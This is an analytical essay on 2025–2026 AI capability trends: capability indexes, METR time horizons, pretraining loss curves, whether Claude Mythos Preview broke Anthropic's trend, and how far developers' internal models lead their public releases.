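*Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons*, written when xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 were the newest models, argues that this catching up plausibly caused the recent acceleration in METR's time horizon. By Grok 4, the catching up was almost complete. If the acceleration then stopped, it would have brought the long-term trend forward by less than a year. The acceleration hasn't stopped on the ECI, where Epoch AI's trend still rose 14 points a year in data up to September 2026. Either RL had more room to grow than the argument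 implied, or something else sustained the acceleration.

Developers didn't all change to large-scale RL at the same time. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI's progress on the ECI roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Many people attribute Anthropic's speedup to AI coding agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist asks why it shouldn't be the same one-time effect of reasoning training that OpenAI saw a year earlier.

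Claude 3.7 Sonnet doesn't fit that idea well. In February 2025, it gained 7.6 AECI points with no change in loss, so Anthropic was already making large gains from post-training well before its trend changed. But one good model doesn't amount to a lasting change in speed, and nostalgebraist's explanation could still be right if Anthropic didn't seriously scale up RL until later in the year.

RL is also hard to isolate as a cause. Epoch AI notes that within the same few months, developers used more RL and spent more compute on each answer, and their models began to produce reasoning tokens. A developer can vary these independently, but most models on the public record changed in all three ways at once.

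### The fall in OpenAI's loss

OpenAI's figures from 2026 present the opposite puzzle. Pretraining improved suddenly, and the capability indexes showed no matching jump.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Loss then hardly changed through GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years after GPT-4. thezvi sees little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 in pretraining, and concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 was almost entirely in post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger GPT-4.5. Loss began falling again with GPT-5.3, and by November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 0.761. The probability that the model assigned to the correct next token (a geometric average) therefore rose from about 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

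Cotra and Denain fitted two connected straight lines to the released models' loss. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterward, roughly seven times as fast. The factor ranges from four to ten depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). METR found no break at that time in the ECI or in its own general score, the METR Capability Index.

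One possible explanation is that pretraining took over from RL as the main source of OpenAI's steps. In a short research note from December 5, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich suggest that models differ both in how well they predict text and in how well they use additional output tokens. Progress in using tokens can raise benchmark scores while loss stays nearly flat. Both capability indexes let models write at length, so they would reflect both kinds of progress. The balance between the two has changed over time in OpenAI's models, and a slowdown in one could have hidden the speedup in the other. The researchers present this as a hypothesis, and Techkoll adds that METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its research reports.

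The sudden fall in loss may have a fairly mundane cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then fixed the problem. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a model from around March 2026, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. By gw's estimate, five or six months passed between Spud and either GPT-6.2 Astra or an internal model with the same pretraining. Outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three to four months. That leaves time for OpenAI to apply its accumulated ideas and then scale up in a few partly overlapping stages, using compute it already had.

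Under the formula for effective compute, a backlog of two years of efficiency gains at sixfold a year could multiply effective compute by 36, nearly as much as in the nine-month example with ten times the compute. That is an upper limit for OpenAI, because it had already used some of that progress in post-training. gw argues that METR should have included this explanation as the baseline for judging others, but doesn't claim it is definitely true. I give it more weight because it doesn't require an unusual change in the pace of research.

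Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but METR sees a less distinct change than at OpenAI, partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling in the years before. The figures that 机器之心 lists don't show when the change began, because they include no model between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in February 2025, and Mythos Preview, in April 2026, and loss fell by 0.029 between those two.

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve may be a measurement artifact. Mowshowitz doubts this but doesn't rule it out, because OpenAI admits that its held-out dataset is small. A small sample alone is an unlikely cause of a bend, because OpenAI scored all 13 models on the same text. An unusually easy or hard sample should shift the whole curve more than it changes its shape. Something that affected only the newer models could bend the curve, for example if their training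 data had come to resemble the test code more closely.

OpenAI changed tokenizers between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which could distort the earlier part of the curve. Mowshowitz mentions a concern that the published figures may not correct for this. If the new tokenizer split the same text into 5% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information and be harder to predict. A model as good as GPT-4 would then have a loss of about 0.96 instead of 0.91. An uncorrected change could hide real progress around 2024, but it couldn't cause the drop in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

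### Growth during a training run

A new model usually overtakes the old one long before anyone uses it. If the run with 38 times the effective compute of its predecessor lasts 100 days at a constant speed, it matches the predecessor's total on day 3. By day 26 it has ten times the predecessor's effective compute, and by day 50 it is only 0.3 orders of magnitude short of its final total, a difference of three or four ECI points.

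Real models halfway through pretraining look worse than this arithmetic suggests. Toward the end of a run, developers commonly reduce the learning rate, which controls how much each update changes the model's weights, and loss then falls more quickly. A snapshot from day 50 is taken before that reduction. It hasn't had any RL either, so it may be useless as an assistant even if it predicts text better than the finished product it will replace. Kaplan notes that developers can also make loss look worse by changing how they reduce the learning rate, without weakening the model that comes out of RL.

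There is little public evidence on how much snapshots differ. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) examined a METR chart of Anthropic's AECI scores in which some models have numbers instead of names. Two of the numbered models share dates with released models and differ from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. dprkay infers that they are different snapshots of the same pretrained models. At the chart's trend of 29 points a year, the gap is about three weeks of progress. If the inference is correct, the differences between snapshots are small, as one would expect from gradual growth.

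The size of a step depends partly on how often a developer measures its models and puts new ones to use. Without version 3.6, users of Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have seen one step of 10.5 AECI points instead of steps of 2.9 and 7.6. A step is harder to divide when the developer changes to a new pretrained model, because staff and customers get little from the new model until post-training has made it usable, and by then it may be far ahead of the old one.

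Smooth progress in loss also doesn't guarantee smooth progress in every skill. On some tests, models do no better than guessing until their loss falls below a certain level, and then improve quickly. OpenAI designed its training system for GPT-4 so that it could use small runs to predict how large ones would behave, but predicting the loss is easier than predicting what a model with that loss can do. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky said about OpenAI's chart that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss.

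Pachocki links a loss of about 0.76 to the first groundbreaking results in mathematics and expects further transformative capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70. Released models would enter that range about five months after GPT-6.2 Astra if they kept improving at the rate Cotra and Denain measured after February 2026. The loss curve gives a rough date for reaching the range, but it does not show what the models will be able to do then.

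## Claude Mythos Preview measured against two trends

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. The model was five to seven months ahead of the trend set by Anthropic's earlier models, but only a month or two ahead of the trend for the whole industry. People argued over which comparison mattered, because a real break in the trend could mean that AI had begun to speed up its own development.

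### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress caused by AI itself, which the company takes to mean a doubling of the pace. A doubling should steepen the line on a chart of AECI scores over time, and Anthropic introduced a test for this in Mythos Preview's system card.

The test uses each Claude model's best configuration and drops any model that didn't beat all of Anthropic's earlier ones. Anthropic then picks an earlier model as the breakpoint, fits one straight line to the scores before it and another to the scores after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the pace didn't change. Anthropic tried three breakpoints. The online notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* list the slopes from Anthropic's chart in AECI points a year.

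| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.8 | 29.6 | 2.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

All three ratios suggest a speedup, but they depend heavily on one model. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview is the only later model, so the steep line is a single step spread over two months. Any developer that improves in steps will produce a steep line if measured from just before a large step to just after it.

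Anthropic checked the result by removing groups of benchmarks and models. It also refitted the index at each past release date, using only the data available then, to test whether every new model looks like a break when it first appears. The size of the bend varied considerably across these checks. Anthropic was most concerned about the choice of benchmarks, because another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker.

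Even so, noise probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 puts Mythos Preview 5.8 points above a line through the company's best models up to Opus 4.6. That is more than the uncertainty Anthropic gives for Mythos 5, a similar model, which has a 95% range of about four points in each direction.

Anthropic attributes the improvement to human research. It interviewed the people involved and concluded that they had made the advances without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence, but also the evidence it can least substantiate in public because the research details are sensitive. Outside reviewers received more information, but the public cannot verify the explanation.

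### The estimate of eight months in two

The best-known outside analysis, *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, starts with scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview, read by eye from Anthropic's chart. At the earlier slope, an eight-point gain would take about six months, but the two models were announced two months apart.

The "over eight months" in the title comes instead from multiplying the two months by the highest slope ratio, 4.28, which gives 8.6 months. This doesn't match the six-month figure, and according to the essay, its reading of the chart may be off. Six months is the safer figure because it doesn't depend on choosing the most extreme breakpoint. With the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, the multiplication gives less than four months.

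The essay then converts 8.6 months of progress into time horizons. It assumes that horizons had been doubling every three months and would keep pace with the AECI. That gives 2.86 doublings, which would raise Opus 4.6's horizon from about 12 hours to 87 hours. If horizons then doubled every month, models could complete tasks that take people more than five working years by the end of 2026. The essay describes this scenario as unlikely and Mythos Preview as probably an outlier.

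### The same step on the public index

Ramez Naam, a technology writer, converted Anthropic's scores to the public ECI to compare Mythos Preview with models from OpenAI and Google. Mythos Preview's converted score was about 161, which Todd describes as on trend in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* Naam's chart contained no new test results. He used a Claude model for the conversion, and *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* found that at least one older model's score on his chart didn't match the public figure. Todd also heard that 161 was probably slightly too high, because Anthropic had anchored its scale to the wrong version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

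Other methods gave nearly the same answer. *How good is Mythos?* estimated a score of 160.35 from published results on benchmarks that Epoch AI uses. Replacing one flawed coding benchmark and adding a few others raised the estimate to 161.5, and a new conversion from the AECI gave 161. These scores put Mythos Preview one to two months ahead of the industry trend, with a range from one month behind to four and a half months ahead.

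No official score settles the matter. Anthropic says that Epoch AI tested the model before its announcement, but Epoch AI's public table doesn't include it. The table does show why the step looks smaller there. In a version that covers models up to mid-June 2026, Epoch AI gives Opus 4.6 155.6 points, so a score of 161 would make Anthropic's own step about 5.4 points instead of the eight on its internal chart. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had already reached 157.9 in March, which leaves a step of about three points for the industry frontier. The trend would have supplied more than one of those three points in the month between the two models. (Epoch AI recalculates scores as it adds data, so other versions of the table differ by a point or two.)

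Other models also caught up quickly. GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.3 on the ECI when OpenAI released it on April 23, 16 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fable 5 scored 161.0 in June. It is the same underlying model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic rated only modestly above Mythos Preview on the AECI. Mythos Preview's true ECI score is therefore unlikely to be far above 161, unless Fable 5's safeguards lowered its score.

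The date used for Mythos Preview also makes it look further ahead of trend. *How good is Mythos?* dates other models by their general release but Mythos Preview by its announcement, when only selected partners could use it.

### METR's measurement

METR tested an early version of Mythos Preview in March 2026 and estimated its 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR added the result to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* on May 8 and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable on its current tasks.

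This result fits both ordinary progress and a large jump. METR (2026) estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023. At that rate, Opus 4.6's 12 hours would grow to about 17 hours after two months, 32 hours after six months, and 48 hours after 8.6 months. All three are inside METR's interval. The essay's forecast of 87 hours, which assumed a faster doubling time, is outside it. On the day of the announcement, Donahue (2026) predicted about 16 hours from the relationship between general capability scores and time horizons in 14 earlier reasoning models.

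METR couldn't give a more precise estimate because it had too few hard enough tasks. The longest task takes a person about 30 hours, so when a model succeeds at most of the long tasks, the estimate depends heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. METR (2026) reports that correcting one modeling mistake in March lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on older ones.

Opus 4.6 had already reached the limits of the test. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives the interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 60.6 hours, which contains the whole interval for Mythos Preview.

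### Possible causes of the step

The simplest explanation is that Mythos Preview was a larger model. It cost about five times as much to use as Opus, and Todd takes this as a sign that it was about five times as large. Price is weak evidence of size, but leaked information also described Mythos Preview as the start of a new tier above Opus.

An increase in scale could easily account for the gap. If a tenfold increase in effective compute adds 11 to 14 points, 5.8 extra points require about three times as much effective compute as Anthropic's usual pace would have provided. This estimate is rough because the conversion rate comes from the public index and the gap comes from Anthropic's. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guessed that Anthropic used about 10<sup>27</sup> operations to train the model. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* points out that this would be roughly normal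 for the industry. If Anthropic had been training smaller models than its competitors and then caught up, that would bend its own curve but not the industry's.

Another possibility is that Anthropic tuned the model to its internal benchmarks, which make up most of the AECI. If tuning had inflated the score, converting the AECI to an ECI should give a much higher figure than the estimate from published benchmarks, but the two differ by less than one point. A difference in subject matter seems more likely. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agentic work (tasks in which a model carries out many steps on its own), while progress on math has more influence on Epoch AI's scores at the top end.

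AI could also have sped up Anthropic's research. Todd considers this less likely than a larger training run or a fluke, because the models available during Mythos Preview's development didn't help researchers enough to cause such a large change. If a feedback loop had started, later models should also have moved further and further above the old trend line.

### Later Claude models

Anthropic's later models stayed on the old trend line at first. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reports that Anthropic released Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview and admitted that it was the weaker model. Opus 4.7 was one point above the old line, within the margin of error. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, Zvi Mowshowitz took this as further evidence that Mythos Preview was above trend because of its size. Opus 4.8 was also on the old line in May,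 and Anthropic said that it did not advance the frontier beyond Mythos Preview.

In June, Mythos 5 was about as far above the old trend line as Mythos Preview had been. Anthropic concluded that the line had shifted upward once and that progress was continuing at roughly its old rate.

In July, Opus 5 became the first Opus model above the old line, but Anthropic gave it 162.1 points, statistically the same as Mythos 5's 161.3. Anthropic then reported 162.0 for Mythos 5.1. Its best score had apparently risen by less than one point since June.

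That plateau was probably an artifact of the benchmarks. In Anthropic's December 2026 figures, Fable 5 scores 169.9, more than eight points above the July score of its twin, Mythos 5, and well outside July's 95% range of 157.3 to 165.4. Fable 5.1 scores another 4.7 points higher. Anthropic recalculates the whole index whenever it adds models and tests, and the most likely cause of the change is harder tests, which can separate strong models that scored about the same on the older ones. Anthropic's error ranges don't cover this problem, because Anthropic calculates them by randomly leaving out some of the existing tests.

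The December figures also allow a comparison of rates on a single scale.

| Period | AECI points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.7 Sonnet (June 2024 to February 2025) | 10.5 | 15 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Fable 5 (February 2025 to June 2026) | 29.4 | 23 |
| Fable 5 to Fable 5.2 (June to November 2026) | 9.5 | 23 |

On these figures, Anthropic's scores rose after June 2026 at the same rate as their average over the previous 16 months, so progress neither returned to its earlier slope of about 15 points a year nor kept accelerating. The published scores include no Claude model between 3.7 Sonnet and Fable 5, so they don't show whether the pace changed with Mythos Preview or earlier. Anthropic reported in August that it was seeing early signs of potential acceleration, so it was less confident than in the spring in ruling out a real change of pace.

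A large increase in model size, on top of a somewhat faster underlying pace, fits this evidence best. The industry curve shows little of the resulting jump in capability because OpenAI was at almost the same level. Anthropic and OpenAI were still close in the summer, when *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reported scores of 61 for Opus 5, 60 for Fable 5 and 59 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis' index.

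### Uneven progress across skills

Mythos Preview was much further ahead on some tests than on others. *How good is Mythos?* gives these estimates of its lead over the industry trend.

| Test | Months ahead |
|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (coding) | 10 |
| SWE-bench Pro (coding) | 3 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (expert-level questions) | 1.6 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, without web search | 1.2 |
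| Cybersecurity tests combined | 0.75 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | About 0 |

The ten-month lead is misleading. OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified and found serious flaws in 59% of those 138, including tests that reject correct answers. A model that solved only the sound problems could score at most about 84%. Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, so it must have passed more than half of the flawed ones, perhaps because it had seen the solutions in training. Anthropic says that memorization is not the main reason for the improvement. But its detector found even more signs of memorization on SWE-bench Pro, the benchmark OpenAI recommends instead, so the three-month lead is uncertain too.

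The low figure for cybersecurity is more surprising, because Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview over its hacking skills. Anthropic's earlier models again partly explain it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, where a model must reproduce known flaws in real software, up from 67% for Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 scored 82% two weeks later.

The two companies' models also performed similarly when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested them on a simulated attack on a corporate network. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, in three of its ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten. Opus 4.6 never finished, but reached step 28 in its best attempt. Counting only completed attacks therefore makes the improvement look more sudden than counting steps does. The simulation had no active defenders, and Mythos Preview failed a harder one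 involving industrial equipment.

The combined cybersecurity estimate also leaves out the test with perhaps the most striking improvement, because other companies' models have no comparable results. Anthropic gave its models crashes from an old version of Firefox and asked them to turn the underlying bugs into working attacks, with some of the browser's defenses removed. In earlier work, Opus 4.6 had succeeded only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded very reliably and could exploit four different bugs, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, unreliably.

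Small improvements can produce jumps like this when a task has many steps and one failure ruins the attempt. If an attack takes ten steps, a model that succeeds at each step 70% of the time completes about 3% of its attempts, while one that succeeds 90% of the time completes about 35%. A general index shows a smaller jump because it averages results across many tasks.

Results on Anthropic's AI research tasks were also uneven. Mythos Preview sped up a piece of chip code by a factor of 399, compared with 190 for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 had reached 427 with an experimental harness. On a compiler-writing task, where no experimental harness complicated the comparison, the pass rate on the complex tests rose from 66% to 77%.

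Later models with similar general scores can still differ greatly in specific skills. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are less than a point apart on the AECI, but Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 in cybersecurity and found it weaker there than Mythos 5. Mythos 5.1 tied with Opus 5 on the index but did far better on cyber tests.

The gap was just as wide in a small biology trial. Anthropic gave each model 24 hours and $10,000 to design 30 proteins that would attach to one muscle-regulating protein but not to a nearly identical one. Mythos 5 delivered all 30, ranked and checked. An early version of Opus 5 produced 17 unranked designs in one of its two attempts, after giving up on telling the two proteins apart, and none in the other. The result is only suggestive because there were so few runs, but the two models' AECI scores would not have predicted it.

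## How capability builds up before release

Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the public heard of it, and fifteen weeks passed before Anthropic released a comparable model to everyone. In the meantime, the company had better AI than its customers. The size of such a lead depends on how fast a developer's models improve and how long the developer takes to release them.

### Rate of progress times release lag

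Suppose a developer's internal models improve by *r* points a month and reach the public *L* months after its staff start using them. On average, the internal-public gap is then

gap = *r* × *L*

At the recent industry trend of 14 ECI points a year, a three-month lag hides 3.5 points.

The capability gap between a developer's staff and the public varies over time because models improve in steps. Suppose a developer finishes a new model every eight months, gains eight points each time, and releases each model two months after its staff get it. The staff are eight points ahead of the public for two months, and then everyone uses the same model for six months. The average gap is two points, but the largest gap may be the one that matters for safety, and it is the full eight points however short the lag is.

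If the lag is constant at *L* months, the public score on any date equals the internal score *L* months earlier, so outsiders see the same slope and the same steps, only later. The shape of the public curve changes when the lag or the rate of progress changes. If internal scores rise by *r* points a month and the lag grows by *g* months every month, the public curve rises at *r*(1 − *g*) points a month.

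The table shows one year at a developer whose internal models had been improving by one point a month.

| Case | Internal gain | Public gain | Gap at start | Gap at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag stays at 3 months | 12 | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Lag grows from 3 to 9 months | 12 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| Lag shrinks from 6 to 2 months | 12 | 16 | 6 | 2 |
| Lag stays at 3 months, but internal progress doubles at the start of the year | 24 | 21 | 3 | 6 |

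In the second case, outsiders would think that progress had halved, although it had not slowed inside the company. In the third, they would see an acceleration that came only from the release of a backlog. The last case is the most worrying because the public curve looks normal for three months, and the gap has already doubled by the time the curve bends.

Something like the last case has happened across the industry. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* estimates that the frontier's rate of progress nearly doubled in 2024. A seven-month lag meant fewer than five ECI points of unreleased progress at the old rate and would mean almost nine at the new one. Developers therefore had to cut their lags nearly in half to keep the gap from growing.

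If the developer with the eight-month cycle doesn't release one of its models, its public score stays flat for 16 months and then jumps 16 points. For the last two of those months, its staff have a model two generations ahead of the one its customers use. Anthropic partly skipped a release in spring 2026, when it kept Mythos Preview from the general public.

### Lags on the public record

Developers rarely say when they finished a model, so outsiders know only a few of the lags before release, and each starts from a different kind of event. The figures for GPT-4 and o1 come from Buck Shlegeris's essay *How useful is the information you get*, written for the AI safety group Redwood Research. The olympiad entry refers to an unnamed OpenAI model that performed at gold-medal level on the problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* reported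 in late August 2025 that the model's release was still months away.

| Model | Start | End | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | End of pretraining, August 2022 | Release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
| o1 | First reports of the project, then called Q*, November 2023 | Release of the first versions, September 2024 | About 10 months |
| OpenAI's olympiad model | Announcement of the result, July 2025 | Still unreleased on August 28, 2025 | Several months at least |
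| Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | Announcement and partner access, April 7, 2026 | 6 weeks |
| Mythos Preview | First internal use, February 24, 2026 | General release of a comparable model, Fable 5, June 9, 2026 | 15 weeks |

The figures in this table start at different stages of development, so they don't show a fall from seven months to six weeks. The GPT-4 figure includes post-training and safety testing, during which the model was still changing. The o1 figure starts even earlier, with a research project whose models were probably much weaker than the one OpenAI eventually sold, and it grows to more than 12 months if measured to the release of the full version of o1 in December 2024. Only the Mythos Preview figures start when staff began using a nearly finished model, and they would be longer if counted from the end of pretraining.

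A developer's own statements can be just as hard to interpret. In early 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had trained "Sonnet" 9 to 12 months earlier. By then Anthropic had released two versions of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in June and October 2024. The lag between training and release was two to five months if he meant the first version, or six to nine months if he meant the second.

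The gap between a company's released and internal models can be concentrated in one subject. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it was holding back its olympiad model, which was stronger at math. Anyone who took GPT-5 as OpenAI's best would have underestimated what the company could already do in math, though not necessarily in other subjects.

### When Anthropic announced and released Mythos Preview

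Accounts conflict on how long Mythos Preview was available internally before Anthropic announced it. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues write in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* that it was available for at least six weeks, while Shlegeris writes that Anthropic published test results one month after internal deployment. Anthropic's system card supports the longer figure, since the time from internal availability on February 24 to the announcement on April 7 was exactly six weeks.

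Sources disagree about whether Mythos Preview was released, mostly because they define "released" differently. 机器之心 lists it with Anthropic's released models and dates it to April, when partners got access. Shlegeris counts it as unreleased because the public never got access. Faisal names it as one of Anthropic's latest internal models in December 2026, which is wrong because by then the model was at least nine months old and the company had several better ones.

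The length of the wait also depends on whose models one counts. Anthropic's staff got Mythos Preview, a better model, only 19 days after the company released Opus 4.6. Customers waited until June, 105 days after staff got access, for a Claude model as good. But on April 23 OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which had about the same general score as Mythos Preview. If one counts every company's public models, Anthropic's staff were ahead for 58 days.

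### METR's tests of internal models

Estimating a gap from a lag requires assuming a rate of progress. Testing the internal models directly avoids that assumption. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the reasoning the models write before answering. The assessment covered February 16 to March 16, and METR published the report on May 19, 2026.

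All four companies confirmed that they had shared their best models from that period. METR found that none of these was significantly more capable than the best publicly documented models as of May 19.

This comparison is between the companies' internal models in February and March and what the public knew in May, so it doesn't rule out a gap. Anything significant that the companies had during the assessment became public knowledge within about two to three months, but in March itself outsiders could still have been well behind. "Publicly documented" is also a weaker condition than "released". By May, Anthropic had documented Mythos Preview thoroughly without offering it to the public.

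The report doesn't express the difference as a ratio of time horizons, and METR's tests could hardly have produced one. The best internal agents had nearly exhausted the task set, with horizons above two working days. Since horizons double roughly every four months, a model two months ahead would have a horizon only 1.4 times as long. The upper end of METR's interval for Mythos Preview was more than six times the lower end, so the tests couldn't have detected a lead that small.

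Some errors in time horizon estimates would matter less when comparing an internal model directly with a public one. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that a systematic error in the human completion times, as large as the usual difference between people, would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, or nearly five months of progress. But if METR tests both models on the same tasks, the error shifts both horizons in the same direction and mostly cancels out of their ratio. It wouldn't cancel if METR had to time new people on harder tasks for the internal model alone.

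Tests at 80% success leave more room because horizons are shorter there. *My picture of the present in AI* put the best public models at a bit over an hour on this measure and expected the best internal ones to do better. This was an informed guess, not a test result.

The terms of METR's access also limit what the public can conclude. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn without METR disclosing it, and each could redact or anonymize private information about itself. METR also tried not to invite comparisons between companies, so readers can't tell which one had the largest internal lead. Even so, the exercise examined models while only employees could use them, which an assessment tied to a release date can't do. Partly for this reason, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls periodic assessments of a whole company much more promising than the current practice.

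Outside assessments also lag behind internal models. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on November 5, covers the models that Anthropic had 113 days earlier, on July 15. METR agreed with Anthropic that the models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. By the time the review was published, Anthropic had newer internal models.

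METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out on the same day. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers. Nathan Calvin, a commentator quoted by thezvi, strongly suspected that the unredacted version contained Anthropic's pretraining loss. A month later, Anthropic published its loss curve, along with scores for three models that nobody outside the company had been able to use.

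### Three unreleased Claude models

机器之心 reports AECI scores of 175.8, 181.8 and 186.3 for these models, which Kaplan's charts place in August, September and November 2026. According to the chart's caption, the November model, which has the lowest loss, is the most capable model Anthropic deploys internally. Employees were therefore already using it, and it wasn't just a snapshot from an unfinished training run.

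Anthropic also released a better model in each of those three months. The dates give only the month, so the internal model could have come before or after the release. The table therefore gives a range for the gap, and the smaller gap applies if the release came first. The last column assumes improvement of 23 points a year, the rate for Anthropic's released models from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2.

| Month | Unreleased model | Previous best release | Release that month | Gap in AECI points | Gap in months of progress |
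|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August | 175.8 | 169.9 (Fable 5) | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 1.2–5.9 | 0.6–3.1 |
| September | 181.8 | 174.6 (Fable 5.1) | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 4.4–7.2 | 2.3–3.8 |
| November | 186.3 | 177.4 (Opus 5.5) | 179.4 (Fable 5.2) | 6.9–8.9 | 3.6–4.6 |

(机器之心 dates Fable 5.2 to September, but Epoch AI's newsletter puts its release on November 9. If the September date were right, the gap that month could have been as small as 2.4 points.)

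When Kaplan published the charts on December 4, Fable 5.2 was already on sale, so the gap was at least 6.9 points. The gap in loss was similar, at 0.225 for the November model and 0.237 for Fable 5.2. Released models had taken five months to improve by about that much, from Fable 5 to Fable 5.2, so the difference equals four to five months of progress.

One can also skip the conversion and check when a released Claude model reached the same score. Opus 5.5 passed the August model's score in September, so customers waited at most two months. No released Claude model had matched the September model's score by December 4, at least 65 days later.

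Three data points aren't enough to establish that the gap widens from month to month, though it appears to. The ranges for August and September overlap, so the gap could have shrunk between them. The scores are also uncertain. Anthropic's earlier 95% range for Mythos 5 extended about four points in each direction, which is more than the smallest possible gap in August and nearly as much as the smallest possible gap in September. Some of this error should cancel when comparing Claude models on the same tests, but Anthropic's published figures don't show how much.

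The points also don't show that progress inside Anthropic has accelerated. The score rose 10.5 points in 62 to 121 days, or 32 to 62 points a year. Even the lower figure is well above 23. But the August model probably wasn't Anthropic's best at the time, because Opus 5.5 scored higher and came out the following month. Starting the line from a weaker model makes it steeper than the true one.

The three models may not be three generations. The August model had a loss of 0.238, almost the same as Fable 5.2's. It could be an early version of Fable 5.2 with less post-training, in which case Anthropic spent ten to fourteen weeks adding 3.6 points before release. It could equally be a separate model that Anthropic abandoned. The charts also don't rule out a newer model that was still in training.

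The measured gap may understate the gap customers experience, because Anthropic scores its models in their best internal configuration, while customers use the public configuration of Fable 5.2. The same difference complicates comparisons with competitors. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4 on Anthropic's index, ten points below the November model, but Anthropic tested it as a customer would use it.

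### OpenAI's unreleased November model

OpenAI had made a similar disclosure two weeks earlier. Pachocki's loss chart included an unreleased model from November with a loss of 0.732, compared with 0.761 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At the rate that Cotra and Denain measured for released models after February 2026, the difference of 0.029 equals about 2.2 months of progress. Other ways of fitting the trend give one and a half to four months.

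The conversion depends on the recent pace continuing. At the pace of 2022 to 2025, the same difference would represent well over a year.

It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning. Outsiders don't know whether the model had gone through that stage or whether anyone at OpenAI was using it for work, and Anthropic has no AECI score for it. The 2.2 months is therefore best read as a lead in pretraining, and OpenAI's lead in finished models could be smaller or larger.

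The way such charts assign dates can make progress look as if it speeds up at the end. Raschka labels the points on OpenAI's chart by release or evaluation date. A released model appears on the day customers got it, some time after OpenAI finished it, but an unreleased model appears when OpenAI tested it. If progress is a steady *r* points per month and the lag is a steady *L* months, the released models form a line that is *L* months late, and the unreleased model is *r* × *L* points above that line (or below it, for loss). A line from the last released model to the unreleased one is therefore steeper than the actual rate of progress.

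Cotra and Denain avoided this problem by leaving the unreleased model out of their fit, so the sevenfold acceleration they found doesn't depend on it. thezvi notes the further gap to the internal model and thinks the whole chart should increase confidence that acceleration will continue. The released models support that view, but the internal model adds little evidence, since a steady two-month lag would put it roughly where it is.

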